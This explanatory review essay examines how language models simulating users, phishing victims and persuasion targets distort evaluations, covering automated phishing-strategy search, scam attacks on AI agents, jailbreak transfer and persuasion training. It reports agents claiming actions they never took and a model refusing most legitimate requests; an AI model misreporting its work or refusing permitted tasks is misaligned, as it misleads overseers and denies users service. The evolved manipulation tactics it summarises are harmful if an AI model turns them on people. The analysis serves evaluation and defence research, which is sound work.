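Chen and colleagues also ran the test, with nearly the same wording, using the models as outside observers who predicted whether the reply would change the poster's view. All eight models were more resistant in this role. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting 80% of replies to 20%, and its two sets of answers matched on only 41% of replies.

Since the model and the replies stayed fixed, the change must come from the role. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster tends to concede, as sycophantic models do, because the argument is addressed to it, while a model playing an observer lacks this tendency. They note that people tend to err the other way, believing that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

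The observer role also brought most of the cue weights closer to people's. However, it made the models too resistant instead of too receptive, and it moved the weight on "I" and "my" in the original post further from the human figure. Researchers could therefore get very different numbers from the same model depending on whether they ask the simulated victim if it would comply or ask a separate judge to predict the victim's reaction.

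### Simulated customers are too easy to deal with

The most thorough comparison of simulated and real conversations concerns customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated user. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

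The simulators wrote more, and more politely, than people. Among the human customers' messages, 29% were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used a politeness marker in 49% of its messages, and people in 15%. It also hedged twice as often as people (14.6% against 7.3%) and switched to another approach more than twice as often (19.1% against 8.4%), where people were more likely to complain. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to imitate users, hedged less than people, in only 3% of its messages. It also gave 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, while people gave 2.6.

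These habits make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%. It did worse with the four simulators trained specifically to behave like users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, so training on human data doesn't by itself make a simulator realistic.

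Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, agent success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Unlike the ChangeMyView study, theirs also compared separate groups of people with one another to set a ceiling for the simulators. The people scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not always more realistic, as Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

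The scorers also made errors. On a three-option scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the people who had taken part in the same conversations did, but it rated task completion slightly lower than they did. τ-bench's automatic reward, which checks the final state of a database without using a language model, also disagreed with people. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the reward marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some of this disagreement may come from known mistakes in τ-bench's tasks.

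Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the behaviour by changing the instructions. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt and one model, so it shows only that changing the instructions can make the simulation worse.

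It is unclear how much of this carries over to simulated victims. A model might be more guarded when playing a scam victim than when playing a customer, because a victim stands to lose if the attacker succeeds, whereas a customer wants the agent to succeed. But a simulator that gives out its order number and email address too early would plausibly be easy for a con artist to exploit too. The human data are also somewhat artificial, because participants were acting out a written task and Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that passed a GPT-5 judge's quality check, which may have removed some of the less cooperative people.

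### When people are the easier target

A simulator can also be much harder to persuade than a person. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on a persuasion game with three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development. The target knows only five of the nine effects and at first prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. Two particular facts would make the target switch to the persuader's choice, but if the persuader reveals everything, the target picks the third proposal.

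In the first experiment, the target was a "rational bot". GPT-4o classified each incoming message by whether it disclosed a fact or asked a question, and a fixed rule determined how the bot responded. The bot chose the proposal that best suited its assigned values, given what it had learned, and ignored everything else. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. The persuader could see what the bot knew and valued in the "revealed" condition, but had to find out by asking in the "hidden" condition.

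Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. They first played the same role with assigned values, and in a third experiment people followed their own values. The table shows the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
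| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance against the bot, but it persuaded about half of the people who played the bot's role. A researcher using the bot to choose a persuader would have picked the human persuaders over o3. Against people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders (51% to 34%, not a statistically significant difference).

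o3 may of course have behaved differently with people. To check, Moore and colleagues took the conversations from the second experiment and worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden condition, o3's messages would have won over the bot 2% of the time, against 51% for the people who actually received them. This is about as direct a comparison of simulator and human responses as one could ask for, because the disclosures are the same on both sides.

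The difference is partly due to the bot's rules. When two proposals look equally good, the bot sticks with the one it preferred first, whereas a person may go along with the persuader if they lose nothing by it. People also tell the persuader what they care about without being asked, so o3 asked them only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition, compared with 4.7 when it faced the bot. But Moore and colleagues point out that this can't fully explain the difference, since a persuader who used the volunteered information well would have convinced the bot too. They think o3 also succeeded through rhetoric, for example by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. Such an argument might change what a person values but could never persuade the bot.

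Simple human error doesn't seem to be the reason, because people with assigned values virtually never made a worse choice than the bot would have. They made the same choice in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%.

The samples are small. The 51% comes from 43 games and the 94% from 18, after Moore and colleagues dropped many games because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. In the second experiment, dropping those games should have left people who reasoned more like the bot, so it probably didn't create the gap.

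A strict simulator can therefore distort tuning as badly as a gullible one. Tuning o3 against this bot would presumably train it to ask more questions and disclose fewer facts. Its score could rise well above 6%, but people already yielded half the time to a persuader that did neither.

### From a difference to an exploit

None of these experiments tuned an attacker. Chen and colleagues used replies that people had already written, Zhou and colleagues kept the agent fixed, and Moore and colleagues used o3 without further tuning. A tuned attacker could learn to exploit a difference between the simulator and people, but whether it does depends on what it can vary and what the scorer rewards.

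Attack models can't exploit some of these differences. If a simulated victim is equally polite whatever the message says, its politeness doesn't help one message beat another. The length of the victim's profile may change how easily the victim yields, but the attacker can't edit the profile. Because simulated victims neglect emotional appeals, tuning would tend to drop those appeals, which could reduce how much it improves attacks on people without inflating any score.

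An attack model is more likely to learn to repeat the victim's vocabulary, since any language model can do this and the simulators appear to reward it. But the simulators in Chen and colleagues' study responded more strongly to length and links, which are also associated with success among people. An attack model tuned against them might well learn tactics that also work on people first, and exploit responses that people don't share only later, if at all.

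## What do automated red-teamers learn from simulated phishing victims?

A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. In automated red-teaming, a program generates attacks, scores them against a target and uses the scores to produce better ones. The target is often a chatbot that the developer wants to protect, so any attack that works on it reveals a real weakness. With phishing, the developer wants to protect people, and the simulated victim only stands in for them, so an attack that fools only the simulated victim is a false alarm.

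Sato and colleagues tuned phishing strategies on a simulated victim and published enough of their instructions and examples to give some idea of what the tuning rewarded.

### Thirty generations of phishing

In the simulated attack, a stranger on a social media platform mentions the victim in a message that links to an imaginary Amazon product page, aiming to get the victim to click. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes the messages, plays the victim and revises the strategies, which are short written instructions for composing messages. The search changes these instructions, not individual messages.

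Each generation has 15 strategies and goes through four steps:

1. The attacker model writes three messages for each strategy.
2. The simulated victim reads each message separately, writes down its reasoning and rates its likelihood of clicking from 1 to 10.
3. The program averages a strategy's three ratings to get $v$, and gives the strategy a fitness of $1.4^v$.
4. The three best strategies pass unchanged into the next generation. Nine new ones each merge two parents, and three more adapt a parent to a psychological theory, which the program draws at random from a list of 250 taken from Wikipedia.

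A strategy's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, which rises by 40% with each extra point on the rating scale. If fitness were the raw rating, going from 2 to 3 would raise the chance by half but going from 8 to 9 would raise it by only an eighth, so the optimisation pressure would weaken as the strategies improved. Over 30 generations, the simulated victim rates about 1,350 messages.

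The median strategy's rating rose from about 4.6 in the first generation to 7.0 in the last. Early strategies relied on curiosity, urgency and special offers. Late ones praised the target's expertise, appealed to their values and mentioned satisfied users. Sato and colleagues describe this as a move to more sophisticated manipulation, and the late strategies do use more techniques. But fitness is scored for the whole strategy, so a useless technique can survive alongside a useful one. One late strategy includes an instruction to stress "system justification bias", the tendency to defend existing social arrangements, and Sato and colleagues concede that this may not mean much in a phishing message. Finding out which techniques influenced the victim would require removing them one at a time.

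Length may also have played a part. The typical message that Sato and colleagues print from the first generation has about 30 words, while the one from the last has about 95. Longer replies did better with both people and models in the ChangeMyView data, but those readers had asked for arguments, whereas phishing targets haven't asked for the messages they receive.

The ratings are also hard to translate into human behaviour. The typical early message, an excited offer from an unknown account, got a 5 out of 10. If a 5 meant a 50% chance of a click, that would be far above the 12% click rate of the control email in Heiding et al.'s trial. A rise of 2.4 points therefore has no obvious equivalent in clicks.

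The gain is 2.4 points on the simulator and unknown on humans, because Sato and colleagues tested no people. They call the effect on real humans uncertain and plan controlled experiments with human participants. They also didn't run a cross-simulator test, and leave GPT, Gemini and Claude to future work. They argue that the method doesn't depend on any feature of Llama, which is probably true, but the strategies it finds may depend on Llama.

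### Victims who have read the warnings

The victim in this first run had no knowledge of phishing. In a second run, Sato and colleagues gave it official British advice that lists five warning signs: authority, urgency, emotion, scarcity and current events. In a third, they gave it descriptions of 16 psychological techniques that scammers use. The ratings still rose in both of these runs, but only gradually. The search shifted towards curiosity, testimonials and a sense of community when the victim had the five warning signs, and towards rapport and an appearance of authenticity when it had the 16 techniques.

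Sato and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers can work around awareness training. It is unclear whether the result would hold for people, because the simulated victim could be either harder or easier to fool than a person. A person may have forgotten the advice by the time a message arrives, whereas the simulated victim is given it every time. But a person may also draw a more general lesson from the advice, such as never clicking on links from strangers, and apply it to messages that show none of the five signs. If the simulated victim mostly compares messages with its list, the search will find messages that exploit gaps in the list.

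The third run suggests that gaps in the list aren't the whole explanation. One of the 16 descriptions warns about messages that use personal details to gain trust, yet the winning strategies still opened with a reference to the user's interests or values.

In a final experiment, the model read the ten highest-rated messages after each generation and used them to rewrite the victim's list of tactics to beware of. The average rating started high, fell sharply between generations 2 and 4, recovered slowly, dropped again around generation 17, and began rising again from generation 24. Sato and colleagues see this as a cat-and-mouse game that favours the attacker, because the defender has to cover every approach and the attacker needs only one that works.

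That may be true of real phishing, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because the design gives the attacker an advantage. The attacker has 15 strategies, while the victim has a single list of at most ten points, an asymmetry Sato and colleagues acknowledge. When the model rewrites the list, it is also instructed to leave out anything irrelevant to the latest messages, so old tricks can drop off the list and start working again.

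### A victim without a past

In the typical late exchange, the attacker claims to have followed the victim's recent reviews of tech gadgets and compliments their expertise. In its stated reasoning, the victim cites this expertise as a reason to appreciate the suggestion, and it rates its likelihood of clicking at 7. The victim in the early example hesitated because it didn't know the sender. The late victim doesn't know the sender either, but doesn't mention this.

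The simulated victim has never reviewed any gadgets. Its instructions contain two account names, the message and a statement that this is its first contact with the sender, and the field for background knowledge is empty. The attacker model made up the reviews, as its instructions allowed when a strategy was too general, and the victim accepted them as facts about itself. A real person who had never reviewed a gadget could check the claim against memory and would conclude that the sender was lying or had the wrong person.

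This looks like a simulator quirk, although that is an interpretation of a single published exchange and no experiment has tested it. The human effect $H(x)$ of such a compliment depends on whether it is true, but the score $S(x)$ can't, because the simulated victim has no past for the claim to contradict. A search that maximises $S(x)$ would therefore not be penalised for false claims about the target's past. The strategies did shift towards claims of this kind. First-generation strategies personalised messages by matching them to the user's interests, whereas the first principle in the summary of late strategies is to mention the user's recent online activity.

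A model playing a victim with no written history tends to accept whatever it is told about that victim. That would make the behavior a product of the role rather than the underlying model. A researcher could test this without involving people by showing the same messages to two sets of simulated victims, one whose written history includes gadget reviews and one whose history rules them out. If the second set gave much lower ratings, part of the original gain came from leaving the history blank. If both sets gave the same ratings, the problem would be worse, because the simulated victims would be ignoring their written history.

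In the simulation's defense, a real attacker can look up what the target has posted and make the compliment true. Accurate personal details may well work on people, in which case the search found a good strategy without doing the research it requires. The strategy would then work only on people with a public record, and only for attackers who read it. The published ratings can't show how much of the 2.4-point rise would remain under those conditions.

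### Counting actions instead of ratings

*From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhishSim, a simulator that counts a compromise only when the simulated victim completes a step outside the chat, such as submitting login details on a malicious site. This is a stricter criterion than having the victim rate its likelihood of clicking, since a victim can give a rating of 7 without taking any action.

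This should remove many of the scorer's quirks. Polite interest no longer counts as success, nor does the word "yes" in an unrelated context. Raising a rating from 8 to 10 also doesn't improve the attacker model's result if the victim would never have acted.

This distinction matters in practice because language models often say they have done things they haven't. In *SEA*, a test of AI agents against social engineering, He, Han and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents claimed to have taken an action, such as transferring money or calling the police, without using the tool for it. Across 160 Chinese-language tasks, the count ranged from 54 for GPT-6 to 287 for Gemini 3.1. A scorer that read only the conversation might have counted all these claims as completed actions.

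Requiring an action does not remove the simulated victim's quirks. The external step in PhishSim is simulated too, so there is no real account behind the password and the victim loses nothing by handing it over. A sycophantic model that agrees to log in will probably fill in the form as well. A victim without a past would presumably accept invented compliments just as readily under this criterion, and then submit its details instead of giving a high rating. An advantage of PhishSim's criterion is that phishing trials on people can also count submitted passwords.

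In *VishBox v2*, Park, Choi and colleagues simulated 571 rounds of voice phishing, in which the scammer telephones the victim. An evaluation involving police experts supported the realism of the procedure. Police officers know how scammers operate, so this is useful evidence about the attacker's half of the conversation. It is weaker evidence about the victim's half, because an officer can recognise a realistic scam without knowing whether a particular person would have given in to a particular sentence.

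### Developers' own tests

Companies that build language models have used simulated victims to judge how dangerous their own models are. Meta's phishing test in CyberSecEval 3 avoids the blank-history problem because each victim has a profile that the attacker can refer to truthfully. In Wan and colleagues' example conversation, the attacker bases its approach on the victim's personal attributes. But the profile gives the attacker everything there is to know about the victim, and no attacker ever has such complete information about a real target.

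Meta ran the test on a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3 405B, which hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. This matters because a model can score low on such a test either by being unpersuasive or by refusing to take part. In OpenAI's Make Me Pay test, a con artist tries to get money out of a simulated mark. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI's o1 got the mark to pay about 25% of the time before OpenAI applied its safety mitigations and about 11% afterwards. The mitigations may have made o1 less willing to manipulate anyone without making it less able to. Neither figure measures how often o1 could get money out of a person.

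OpenAI also built a related game, Make Me Say. According to Inspect Evals, the tested model wins if it gets another model, which plays a human, to say a secret codeword before that model guesses what the word is. GPT-4o won 30% of the time in a set-up with 50 codewords and 32 attempts at each. With 1,600 attempts, the standard error would be only about 1.1 points if they were independent, so this is a fairly precise estimate of how often GPT-4o beats the simulated human. A talkative player has more chances to say the codeword, and simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study wrote far fewer very short messages than people did. If the simulated human in Make Me Say is similarly talkative, the win rate overstates how easily the tested model could win against a person.

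These tests have had little checking against people. Meta had four people check its judge but didn't compare its simulated victims with real ones, and the published Make Me Pay percentages don't include a human payment rate for comparison. Both tests are still publicly available, Meta's in its open suite and Make Me Pay in a version for Inspect, but that doesn't establish that either company still bases decisions on them. As late as February 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) rated the model's persuasion risk as medium.

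The same document describes attacks that worked best on the model they were developed against. OpenAI tested several models on a set of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to produce content it should refuse, which red-teamers had developed against o3-mini alone. They produced unsafe output from o3-mini 74% of the time, but only 50% from GPT-4o, 49% from GPT-4.5 and 37% from o1. This didn't surprise OpenAI, given how the set was developed. But a second set, made for OpenAI's deep research system, worked less often on that system (33%) than on GPT-4o (60%), presumably because deep research was more robust to begin with.

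These figures come from jailbreaks rather than phishing, and they can't separate how well the attacks fit each model from how weak that model is in general. Still, if attacks can lose a third or more of their success between two models from the same company, we shouldn't expect attacks tuned on Llama 3.1 8B to work equally well on people.

### When the target really is a language model

AI agents can now read messages and make payments for their owners, so a scammer can try to deceive the agent instead of the owner. The main problem with simulated victims is that an odd phrase may work on a language model but not on a person. This problem disappears when the target is an agent with its owner's passwords, because a scammer can exploit the model's response to that phrase.

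He and colleagues wrote 320 scam tasks for such agents, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists. The agent can check the attacker's claims in more than 30 simulated apps, which share one detailed profile of its owner. At the two easier difficulty levels, the agent can also call relatives, who truthfully deny the attacker's story. At the third level nobody answers, and at the fourth an accomplice answers and confirms the story. The attack succeeds if the agent's logged actions lose money or leak sensitive information. GPT-5.4 plays the attacker and the accomplices. Its success rate on the Chinese tasks ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

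He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to defend itself, using a method they call META-SEA. GPT-5.4 wrote 48 training tasks, carried out the attacks, studied the results, and revised both the tasks and its written notes on what works. Reinforcement learning updated Qwen3-8B's parameters, while GPT-5.4's stayed fixed. Training used none of the 320 human-written tasks, so they serve as a separate test. The table also shows how the agents handled 40 legitimate Chinese-language requests from real contacts.

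| Defender | Attack success, Chinese | Attack success, English | Legitimate requests completed | Completed after verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 84.3% | 90.0% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, META-SEA | 38.8% | 41.3% | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 16.3% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Training cut the number of successful attacks by more than half in both languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 was harder to deceive than the trained defender, but partly because it refused so many requests. The trained defender still completed most legitimate requests and usually verified them first. People wrote the test tasks independently of the training tasks, so these results are good evidence that the defender learned more than the details of its training scripts.

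The defender may still have learned GPT-5.4's habits. GPT-5.4 carried out the attacks in both training and testing, so a defender that had only learned to recognize its style would also have improved. He et al. acknowledge that using one attacker may bias the results. Running the same tasks with a different attacker model would address this, and testing against human scammers would be better still. The simulated apps also lack obstacles such as multi-factor authentication, which might stop some of these attacks in real life.

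Longer training may also have weakened the defender. On a subset of 40 tasks, attack success fell from 72.5% after the first round of training to 55% after the third and 40% after the fifth, then rose to 45% after the seventh. Early overfitting to the training attacks would produce this pattern, but the final rise is only two tasks out of 40 and could easily be chance.

He and colleagues also had three language models write attack tasks from scratch, given only the domain and difficulty level. The most successful set worked 31.3% of the time against the untrained Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.3% for the human-written tasks. The model-written attacks opened with requests for large sums, lacked an emotional hook, and referred to facts about the owner that didn't exist. These made-up facts resemble the invented gadget reviews, but Sato and colleagues' victim had no records to check and rewarded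 the invention, whereas these agents could look up the owner's profile. He and colleagues didn't measure how much each mistake lowered the success rate, so their results support the blank-history interpretation but don't confirm it.

### How overfitting distorts risk estimates and defences

A simulator score can make an attacker model look more capable than it is. A reader who sees a rating rise from 4.6 to 7.0 may conclude that automated phishing has become about 50% more effective, when an unknown part of that rise comes from the simulated victim's lack of memory. A model that happens to score well against the simulator can also outrank one that is better at deceiving people, and a company may then put its strictest safeguards on the wrong model.

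Simulated victims can also make the danger look smaller than it is, because a search finds only attacks that are within its scope and that score well on the simulator. Sato and colleagues chose social media messages partly because language models tend to refuse to impersonate institutions such as banks. Their search therefore never tried one of the most familiar kinds of phishing. They also left out longer conversations and the victim's circumstances, so the search couldn't test whether people click more readily when they are tired or in a hurry. A search may also discard attacks that are within its scope, such as emotional appeals, if the simulator underrates them as the models in Chen and colleagues' study did.

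The comparison by He and colleagues gives some idea of how large this second error can be. A developer who tested Qwen3-8B only on attacks written by language models would have estimated its vulnerability at 31% or less, but human-written attacks succeeded 84% of the time.

A single study can easily overstate some dangers and understate others. The attacks its search finds may be less harmful than they appear, while the search misses the ones that would do the most harm. The estimated average danger could then be about right by luck, but anyone who used the results to decide what to defend against would still prepare for the wrong attacks.

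Researchers use simulated attacks to build defences. Sato and colleagues suggest that their evolved strategies could improve phishing detection and user education. Tewari and colleagues built a detector, PhishGate, on conversations generated by PhishSim, and report that it improves on an existing real-time method but is still brittle. If the simulated attacks depend on quirks of the simulated victims, a detector built on them may learn to catch messages that no real person would have fallen for.

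Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90% of the attacks that rely on simulator quirks and 40% of all others. If 80% of the attacks in its test set rely on quirks, it catches 80% of them overall and looks effective. If only 10% of real attacks do, it catches 45% in use. The test can't reveal this drop because its attacks came from the same simulator as the training data. Staff training has a similar weakness, since employees who have learned to distrust compliments from strangers may be no better at spotting a fake invoice.

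Attacks tuned to a target can still be good training material. When He and colleagues stopped GPT-5.4 from revising its tasks and notes during training, attack success on the 40-task subset was 62.5%, compared with 40% when it could revise them, so the defender learned more from attacks that adapted to it. But those attacks adapted to the model being trained, and the human-written tasks provided an independent check. Attacks evolved against a simulated person adapt to the simulator instead. Showing that they are useful for training people would require testing whether employees who have practised on them fall for fewer phishing emails from another source.

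## What do persuaders learn from simulated listeners?

Sato and colleagues' search rewrote a list of phishing strategies but never changed the model that used them. Persuasion researchers often train the model itself, so it can learn whatever tactics work on the simulated listener and repeat them in new conversations. Most of these experiments concern legitimate persuasion, such as getting a colleague to adopt a new procedure. But the persuader has the same role as the attacker model in a phishing test, and it can overfit to the simulated listener in the same way.

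In each round of training, the persuader talks to a simulated listener, a scorer rewards the conversation, and an update adjusts the persuader's parameters. The listener is "frozen", meaning that its parameters never change, and it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. A trick that works on it once can therefore keep working throughout training, whereas a person may learn to recognise the trick.

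The newer experiments train the persuader with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The persuader holds several conversations about the same situation, and GRPO reinforces the messages from conversations whose reward was above the group's average. If every conversation gets the same reward, GRPO reinforces none of them.

### An early gap between the judge and people

*SOTOPIA* (2023) is an environment in which language models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a reluctant friend to join a trip. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 wrote the situations and rated from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its goal. One kind of training taught Mistral-7B to imitate highly rated conversations between two copies of GPT-4. Another used the top-rated fifth of Mistral-7B's own conversations, and the best model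 received both kinds.

The trained models then played 28 difficult conversations with GPT-3.5, and both GPT-4 and paid annotators rated the results.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 |
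| GPT-4, no extra training | 5.89 | 5.25 |

Training on both raised the model's rating from GPT-4 by 2.46 points, but its rating from people by only 1.40. GPT-4 rated the trained model almost as highly as itself, while people rated it nearly a point lower than GPT-4. Wang and colleagues report that the gap between the two sets of ratings grew as training optimised for GPT-4's scores.

The growing gap suggests overfitting to the judge rather than a tendency by GPT-4 to exaggerate every improvement, because the judge was fairly accurate for models that weren't trained on its ratings. The difference between Mistral-7B without this training and GPT-4 was 2.64 points in the judge's ratings and 2.36 in people's, or 89% as large. The gain from training was only 57% as large in people's ratings as in the judge's. The optimisation pressure was also mild by the standards of later work. But with only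 28 conversations, the gain in people's ratings just misses statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the 57% could be off by a lot.

As in Meta's check of its phishing judge, the annotators read the conversations but did not take part in them, so the comparison tests the scorer, not the simulated listener.

### Five judges against human raters

In *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers had GPT-4o read whole conversations and rate each message on how much it helped the speaker's goal, the relationship, and the exchange of knowledge. They trained a reward model to predict these ratings from the conversation so far, then used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO.

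Yu and colleagues argue that their model's gains don't come from gaming the scorer, because the gains hold up with five conversation partners, five judge models and human raters. The results with different partners give this argument some support. The model did better with all five after reinforcement learning, but the gain ranged from 1.48 points with GPT-4o to 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The human ratings are less reassuring. They cover three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: one trained by the older SOTOPIA-π method, one by reinforcement learning with only the goal reward, and one trained with all three rewards.

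| Training | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| All three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The first step raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.37 and people's by 0.39. The second raised GPT-4o's by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09. All five judge models gave the second step a substantial gain, from 0.56 to 0.90. The human ratings come without margins of error, so the true human gain may be larger than 0.09. Taken at face value, though, the tuned model's ratings rose substantially even with four judges that had no part in its training, while people hardly noticed the difference. This isn't very surprising, because models' ratings tend to match one another more closely than they match people's, as they did on the ChangeMyView replies.

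GPT-4o's ratings of the final model's conversations correlated strongly with people's ratings (0.87), and the correlation was weaker for the other two versions. A judge can evidently be good at telling a model's better conversations from its worse ones and still overstate how much the model has improved.

### A listener with a hidden profile

In these two experiments, the reward came from a judge outside the conversation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead takes much of the reward from the listener. The paper introduces a simulator, PERSUARENA, and a training method for it, PROBE-RPO.

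Each scenario in PERSUARENA gives the listener a profile that the persuader can't see. In one, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade the head of critical care to give up a treatment protocol he helped develop. The department head's profile includes a fear that a change would bring two past complications back under review, low trust in the officer's intentions, and a tendency to become more stubborn if the change looks administrative. The profiles use four kinds of resistance: a firmly held belief, a threat to the person's identity, dislike of being pressured, and ambivalence.

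The listener also has written rules for deciding, which it must check in this order after every message:

1. If the persuader has added nothing new for two or more turns, end the conversation undecided.
2. If there is no concrete request yet, keep talking.
3. If the request goes against the listener's values, reject it.
4. Otherwise, accept if every concern is resolved. Accept conditionally if all that remains is something outside the conversation to verify, such as a document. Reject if a core concern is still open and the last message did nothing about it, and keep talking in any other case.
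5. End the conversation undecided if the listener needs time to think.

A conditional acceptance gives the persuader two more exchanges to turn it into a full one, and a third rejection ends the conversation.

Liu and colleagues base the profiles on psychological research, such as findings that pressure increases resistance and that trust is easier to lose than to gain. But the program does not track the listener's trust or annoyance. The listener is Qwen3-14B with a long prompt, so these effects appear only if the model responds to the conversation as the theory predicts. No study with human participants has checked the profiles.

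### Paying the persuader for changes of mind

A persuader rewarded only for the final decision gets no information about which of its messages helped. PROBE-RPO therefore questions the listener after every turn. It makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds a yes/no question, and reads the listener's probabilities of answering yes or no. It then discards the copy so that the questions never affect the conversation.

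There are three questions, or probes. They ask whether the persuader has understood what really worries the listener, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. For turn $t$ and probe $k$, let $p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k}$ and $p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}$ be the two probabilities. Then

$$s_{t,k} = p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}, \qquad B_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{t,k}, \qquad r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

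where $K$ is the number of probes, here 3. Each $s_{t,k}$ runs from −1 (a certain no) to 1 (a certain yes). $B_t$, their average, is what Liu and colleagues call the listener's belief, with $B_0$ measured before the persuader's first message. The reward for the turn, $r_t$, is half the change in belief. Added up over a conversation of $T$ turns, these rewards come to $(B_T - B_0)/2$, so the persuader can't earn more by dragging the conversation out.

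The total reward for a conversation is

$$R = R^{\text{goal}} + R^{\text{strategy}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

$R^{\text{goal}}$ is 3 for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. For $R^{\text{strategy}}$, a judge model grades the persuader's technique from 1 to 5, and the program subtracts 3 to give a score from −2 to 2. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much changes in belief count, and was 0.5 in the main experiment.

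For each scenario, the persuader holds four conversations. The update for a message in turn $t$ of conversation $i$ depends on its "advantage":

$$A(i,t) = \frac{R^{\text{out}}_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma} + \sum_{u=t}^{T_i}\left(\lambda\, r_{i,u} - \mu\right)$$

Here $R^{\text{out}}_i$ is the conversation's goal reward plus its strategy reward, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that sum over the four conversations. $T_i$ is the conversation's last turn, $r_{i,u}$ is the belief reward at turn $u$, and $\mu$ is the average of $\lambda r$ over every turn of the four conversations. The first term gives every message in a successful conversation equal credit. The second gives more credit to messages that came before a large rise in belief, and can still guide training when all four conversations end the same way.

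### From undecided to yes

Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on 120 new scenarios. The table shows how the conversations ended.

| Persuader | Accept | Accept conditionally | Undecided | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Trained on the goal reward | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Trained on goal and strategy rewards | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
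| Trained on the belief reward only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| PROBE-RPO (all three rewards) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted only | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |

PROBE-RPO won full acceptance from simulated listeners in 52.5% of scenarios, 47.5 percentage points more than the untrained model. The best version without the belief reward reached 35.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models that received only a prompt, reached 25.8%. In 58 scenarios, PROBE-RPO won full acceptance and the untrained model didn't, and in 40 of those the untrained model had left the listener undecided. Rejections also became more common after training.

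The 16.7-point lead over the version without the belief reward is probably less certain than it looks. Liu and colleagues trained each version only once, and the version that scored 35.8% had scored only 21.7% twenty training steps earlier. The 52.5% is also the best result among seven saved models they tested on these scenarios, but the next one from the same run scored 50.8%, so picking the best model can't explain much of the lead.

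In about 80% of conversations, the trained persuader opens by asking about the listener's concerns. It then moves on to concrete plans and asks for a commitment. A human sales trainer would recommend much the same approach. However, the prompt gives every persuader similar advice and explains what each of the listener's decisions means and how to respond to it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that success partly measures how well a model follows this protocol.

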